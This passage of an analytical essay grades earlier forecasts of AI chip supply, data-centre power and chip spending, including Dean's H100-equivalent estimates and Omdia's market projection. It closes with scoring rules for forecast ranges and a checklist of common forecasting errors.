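The September figure is the 16 million sold a year earlier multiplied by the 2.6x growth that Epoch AI reported in November. If both cover the same twelve months, the stock passed Dean's 2026 figure about three months early.

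The assessment of Dean's forecast of 18 million has changed with each version of the data. In early January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's first total, just over 15 million, which made the forecast look too high. By the end of that month, Epoch AI had raised its count of Google's chips and added part of the fourth quarter, bringing the total to 18.1 million, almost exactly Dean's number. With the whole quarter included, the total is about 20 million, and the forecast looks too low. If "available" means switched on, the total is 16 million and the forecast is again too high. A 10% miss is smaller than these differences, so it is fair to call the forecast about right.

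### Which factor missed

Dean's two factors need to be graded separately. The efficiency factor measures computing per unit of chip area. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times the computing of an H100 on twice the silicon, so its gain per unit of area is only 1.26x. Comparing Dean's 1.35x with the growth in computing per chip, which was 2.4x between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, would wrongly suggest that Dean had badly underestimated efficiency.

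Dean expected the average chip of 2025 to have 1.22 times the H100's computing power per unit of area. The Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's table for January to September 2025 average 1.23 times without the H20, which Nvidia deliberately made slower for China, and 1.12 times with it (assuming that an H20 uses as much silicon as an H100). Growth since 2024 was 1.19x without the H20 and 1.36x with it. Dean's forecast did fairly well, but the close match between 1.36x and Dean's 1.35x depends on Nvidia selling fewer H20s.

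The forecast was further off on production. Dividing actual sales by Dean's efficiency figures gives 5.9 million H100-sized chips in 2024 and 10.7 million in 2025, a growth of 1.8x, compared with the roughly 1.65x Dean had expected.

Dean reached the 1.65x by assuming that packaging and memory output would double each year, then lowering the result to account for harder manufacturing. The assumed doubling was higher than the suppliers' own projections, since TSMC had announced packaging growth of 1.6x a year and SK Hynix expected similar growth in demand for its memory. For packaging, the assumption was close to correct, as capacity grew about 2.2x a year in 2024 and 2025. Dean probably subtracted too much for manufacturing difficulty.

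### Half the power

The power forecast was too low by about a factor of two. Dean expected 15 GW of AI data-centre capacity, while Europe 2031 puts it at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The Decoder's figure of "over 10 GW" isn't comparable because it covers only the chips.

The extra hardware explains only a factor of 1.1 of the difference in power, and the rest comes from higher power use per H100e. Dean assumed that an H100 needs 1,000 watts in a data centre, while Epoch AI's overheads imply at least 1,530. On the baseline, AI hardware would need about 61 GW by the end of 2026, roughly what Dean expected for the end of 2027.

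### The wafer claim

Dean also wrote that wafer production was "very unlikely to bottleneck AI chip production over the next three years". Dean estimated that AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre wafers in 2023. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, the share would stay below about 40% through 2027.

The arithmetic has held up well, although wafers ran short in 2026. Doubling from 3% gives 12% in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take 86% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, which is about 35% of both processes combined, not counting AI chips made on the older one.

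Dean was wrong to infer spare capacity from a modest average share. Most new AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time, and unused capacity on the older process couldn't make them. The error is partly defensible because the industry is producing more than the forecast required. The baseline for 2026 needs about 20 million H100-sized chips, against Dean's 16 million, and at the lower volume there might have been no shortage. Dean also identified wafers as a limit, but expected them to slow production growth to about 1.25x a year only after 2027, which was a year or two late.

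### The authors' own grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast the world was moving compared with the group's own scenario. A score of 1x means on schedule, and 0.5x means half as fast. The paper gives an overall score of about 0.65x but judges compute growth "mostly on pace".

Seven of the authors' 15 graded predictions were about compute. Averaging all 15 equally would have raised the overall score to 0.75x, so the authors averaged by category instead and reported the lower score. That is some reason to trust the grading, although they graded their own predictions.

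A similar calculation for the hardware stock gives about 1.2x. On Dean's path, the stock would have reached 20 million in mid-February 2026. It actually reached that level about seven weeks earlier, only nine months after the forecast's starting point.

The possible exception was the largest training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had yet used much more compute for one run than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. This counts against a forecast of training compute, but it is very weak evidence against a forecast of chip supply, because companies choose how to divide their chips among uses.

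The project has since lowered its long-range forecast. According to Europe 2031, the project's 2025 work implied 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. A draft of the Europe 2031 page puts the newer figure at 300 GW, and the published version attributes the slower growth mainly to limits on EUV machines.

The 31% cut understates the reduction in projected growth because the new forecast starts from a higher base. The old forecast had capacity growing 29-fold, from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 435 GW, while the new one has it growing tenfold, from 30 GW to 300 GW. The old figure was also hard to reconcile with Dean's own text. If production growth had slowed to 1.25x a year after 2027 and efficiency had kept improving as Dean assumed, the total for 2030 would have been about 245 GW.

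### Omdia's flat market

In August 2025, the research firm Omdia (2025) forecast that sales of AI data-centre chips would rise from $123 billion in 2024 to $207 billion in 2025, but to only $286 billion by 2030. The 2025 forecast was good, since Epoch AI's estimates of spending on AI chips that year total about $196 billion. But the 2030 forecast implies that growth would drop from 67% in 2025 to an average of under 7% a year afterwards.

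Nvidia alone has probably already passed the 2030 figure of $286 billion. Its licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $120 billion for the quarter. At that rate, it would reach the 2030 figure in well under a year.

The two numbers cover different things. Omdia included every vendor, plus ordinary processors with built-in AI hardware, while Nvidia's revenue includes networking, complete systems and gaming chips. If a third of Nvidia's revenue fell outside Omdia's definition, which is a guess, the rest would still be about $320 billion a year. Rounding in the 2% makes that figure uncertain by a fifth or more. The four largest buyers' capital budgets imply a similar amount, about $321 billion of chip purchases in 2026.

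Omdia expected a slowdown because companies were moving to smaller, specialised models and each generation of models needed less computing for the same work. Both may well have happened. But Omdia's assumption that they would reduce total spending was weak, because cheaper AI also gives people reasons to use more of it. The 30% rise in chip rental prices during 2026 suggests that growth in use outweighed the efficiency gains.

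Omdia's forecast for 2030 could still be right if spending collapses before then, so a strict grader would leave it open and mark only the predicted path to 2030 as wrong. Compute could still grow even if spending stayed nearly flat. If a dollar bought 45% more computing each year, $286 billion would buy about 120 million H100e in 2030, roughly nine times the 2025 total.

### An older forecast of electricity use

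Forecasters have also erred by assuming that growth would continue. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that American data centres had used about 61 TWh of electricity in 2006. It projected over 100 TWh for 2011 if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated about 70 TWh for 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. Use in 2011 was therefore probably about a third below the projection. The 2008 recession slowed server purchases, and operators learned to run more work on each server and use less power for cooling. The agency had described many of those efficiency measures in its alternative scenarios, which a reader who looked only at the headline projection would have missed.

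IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a current projection that allows an early check. It projects growth from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, which implies about 555 TWh in 2026. Another year of 17% growth would give 567 TWh, too close to the projection to tell the two apart. The AI portion is a better test because its projected growth rate is only half its 2025 rate.

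### Right totals and wrong factors

A forecast's total can be nearly right even when its components are wrong. Dean's stock for the end of 2024 was 8.5 million H100e, while Epoch AI's table gives 6.9 million. Most of the gap comes from Dean's assumption that 2 million H100e existed before 2023. Epoch AI counts about 0.3 million sold in 2022. To supply the other 1.7 million, Nvidia would have needed to sell the equivalent of over 5 million A100s before 2022, and it sold only about 0.7 million in 2022. Dean's end-2024 stock was thus about 1.6 million too high, which nearly cancelled the error in his forecast of 2025 sales, which was about 2 million too low.

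An error in the opening stock won't cancel an error in sales growth for long, because the opening error stays the same size as the stock grows, while the growth error compounds.

The forecast for the leading AI company shows how such a match can mislead. Dean expected it to use about 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2026 (roughly 4 GW out of 29). Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year, so 4 GW looks reasonably close. But with a world total near 61 GW, 5–6 GW is a share of only 8–10%. Someone who corrected the world total but kept Dean's 18% share for late 2027 would forecast about 21 GW for one company, while OpenAI's internal forecast is in the low double digits.

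(Better data for this comparison now exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the compute that five leading developers use.)

A forecast can also get the total wrong when most of its factors are sound. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson's forecasts of AI progress came close on spending and computing per dollar, according to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But they forecast that algorithms would improve 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%, which compounds to a 65-fold difference over five years. The spending and price estimates were still worth using in the next forecast.

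A forecaster should update Dean's power forecast the same way, keeping the chip count and replacing the watts. When a forecast matches the outcome by luck, the forecaster should still correct each part that was wrong, even if the new total would have scored worse on the old question.

### Scoring a range

Dean gave single figures and labelled them "uncertain but informed", so nobody can check whether the uncertainty was the right size. A range extending a factor of 1.5 either side of each figure would have included the actual 2025 stock but not the actual power.

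A good score for a range has to reward narrowness, or forecasters could win by saying "between one chip and a trillion". One common rule for a 90% range, applied here to logarithms, is:

score = ln(top ÷ bottom) + 20 × log distance from the range to the outcome

The second term is zero if the outcome falls inside, and lower scores are better. The 20 comes from dividing 2 by the 10% chance of a miss. Take two ranges around the baseline's 134 million H100e sold by the end of 2027, with invented outcomes:

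| Outcome | Range of 89–201 million | Range of 112–161 million |
|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 180 million | 0.81 | 2.62 |

The narrow range scores better when the outcome falls inside it, but one miss worsens the score by more than several hits improve it. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the wide range would be the better choice whenever 180 million had more than a 20% chance.

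One result is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's ranges are generally too narrow. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten 90% ranges will miss one on average, and will miss three or more about 7% of the time if the forecasts are independent. Ten forecasts from one compute model are far from independent, because a bad price estimate or a war would cause errors in most of them at once.

A forecast can stay steady because it is accurate or because its makers are slow to revise it. SemiAnalysis, answering claims that half of the data centres due in 2026 were late, wrote that its forecast of North American capacity for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months. The change was about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and under 5% for space they lease. SemiAnalysis was describing a product it sells, and a count of actual capacity at the end of 2026 will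 be better evidence of whether the forecast was accurate.

It also helps to decide in advance what would change a grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which checks an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, does this for each of its verdicts. The provisional verdict on Dean's forecast of 100 million is "too low", but that should change if the industry sells fewer than about 48 million H100e in 2027, a growth of less than 1.5x on the baseline's 2026 sales.

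### When the condition fails

Conditional forecasts are harder to grade because at most one branch comes true. In the Metaculus pair on US computing restrictions, only one forecast was void, the one that assumed a restriction. The other, for April 2027, remains open and will get an ordinary score.

Annulling a conditional question when its condition isn't met gives forecasters a reason to answer honestly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a restriction a 10% chance and thinks that, if there is one, AI systems would have a 50% chance of reaching the milestone after 2028. If Metaculus counted every unmet condition as a "no", the best answer would be 5%, the chance of both things happening, which mostly reflects how unlikely a restriction is. When Metaculus scores the answer only if a restriction happens, the best answer is the 50% that the question asked for.

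If the restriction doesn't happen, forecasters who gave a probability for it can still score that probability. On the Brier scale, a forecast of 20% gets 0.08 and a forecast of 60% gets 0.72. They should also replace their overall forecast with the one they made for the case without a restriction. In the earlier example of a spending cut by the five largest buyers, ruling out a cut raises the chance of passing 500 million H100e from 0.48 to 0.6, and the forecaster can eventually score the 0.6.

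The result can't show whether the 15-month gap between the two Metaculus forecasts was right. Most forecasters will also never learn how good their estimates conditional on a war over Taiwan were, because an event with a 5% chance doesn't happen 19 times in 20, and forecasts conditional on it then can't be checked. Smaller events can test part of the reasoning. For example, the loss of the Chinese market for H20s tested the reasoning about the redirection of chips.

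Forecasters can only score a factor if they put a number on it. Dean's "very unlikely" might mean 2% or 15%. The wafer shortage would be a serious failure for someone who said 2% but a moderate surprise for someone who said 15%.

### A reviewer's checklist

Most of these errors are visible before the outcome arrives.

| Error | Visible sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched units | Two figures for one date differ by a factor of two or three | 10 GW for chips and 30 GW for data centres in early 2026 |
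| A changing denominator | A share jumps just as its description changes | *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute* goes from 12% of advanced logic to 60% and 86% of 3-nanometre wafers |
| Range too narrow | The range for 2029 is no wider than the one for 2027, or revisions keep landing outside it | A fitted growth rate's error range, reused as a forecast |
| Factor counted twice | Two adjustments trace back to one shortage or one announcement | A cut for scarce memory, then another to match the IEA |
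| Limit assumed permanent | Capacity stays the same every year, with no lead time for expansion | Packaging held at its 2023 level |
| Slack assumed permanent | Nobody has set a date for checking an input that "won't bind" | Wafers in 2026 |
| Growth that stops without a cause | The growth rate falls sharply in the first year after the data end | Omdia's drop from 67% to under 7% |
| Errors that cancel | The total is close, but its parts miss in opposite directions | Dean's opening stock and 2025 sales |
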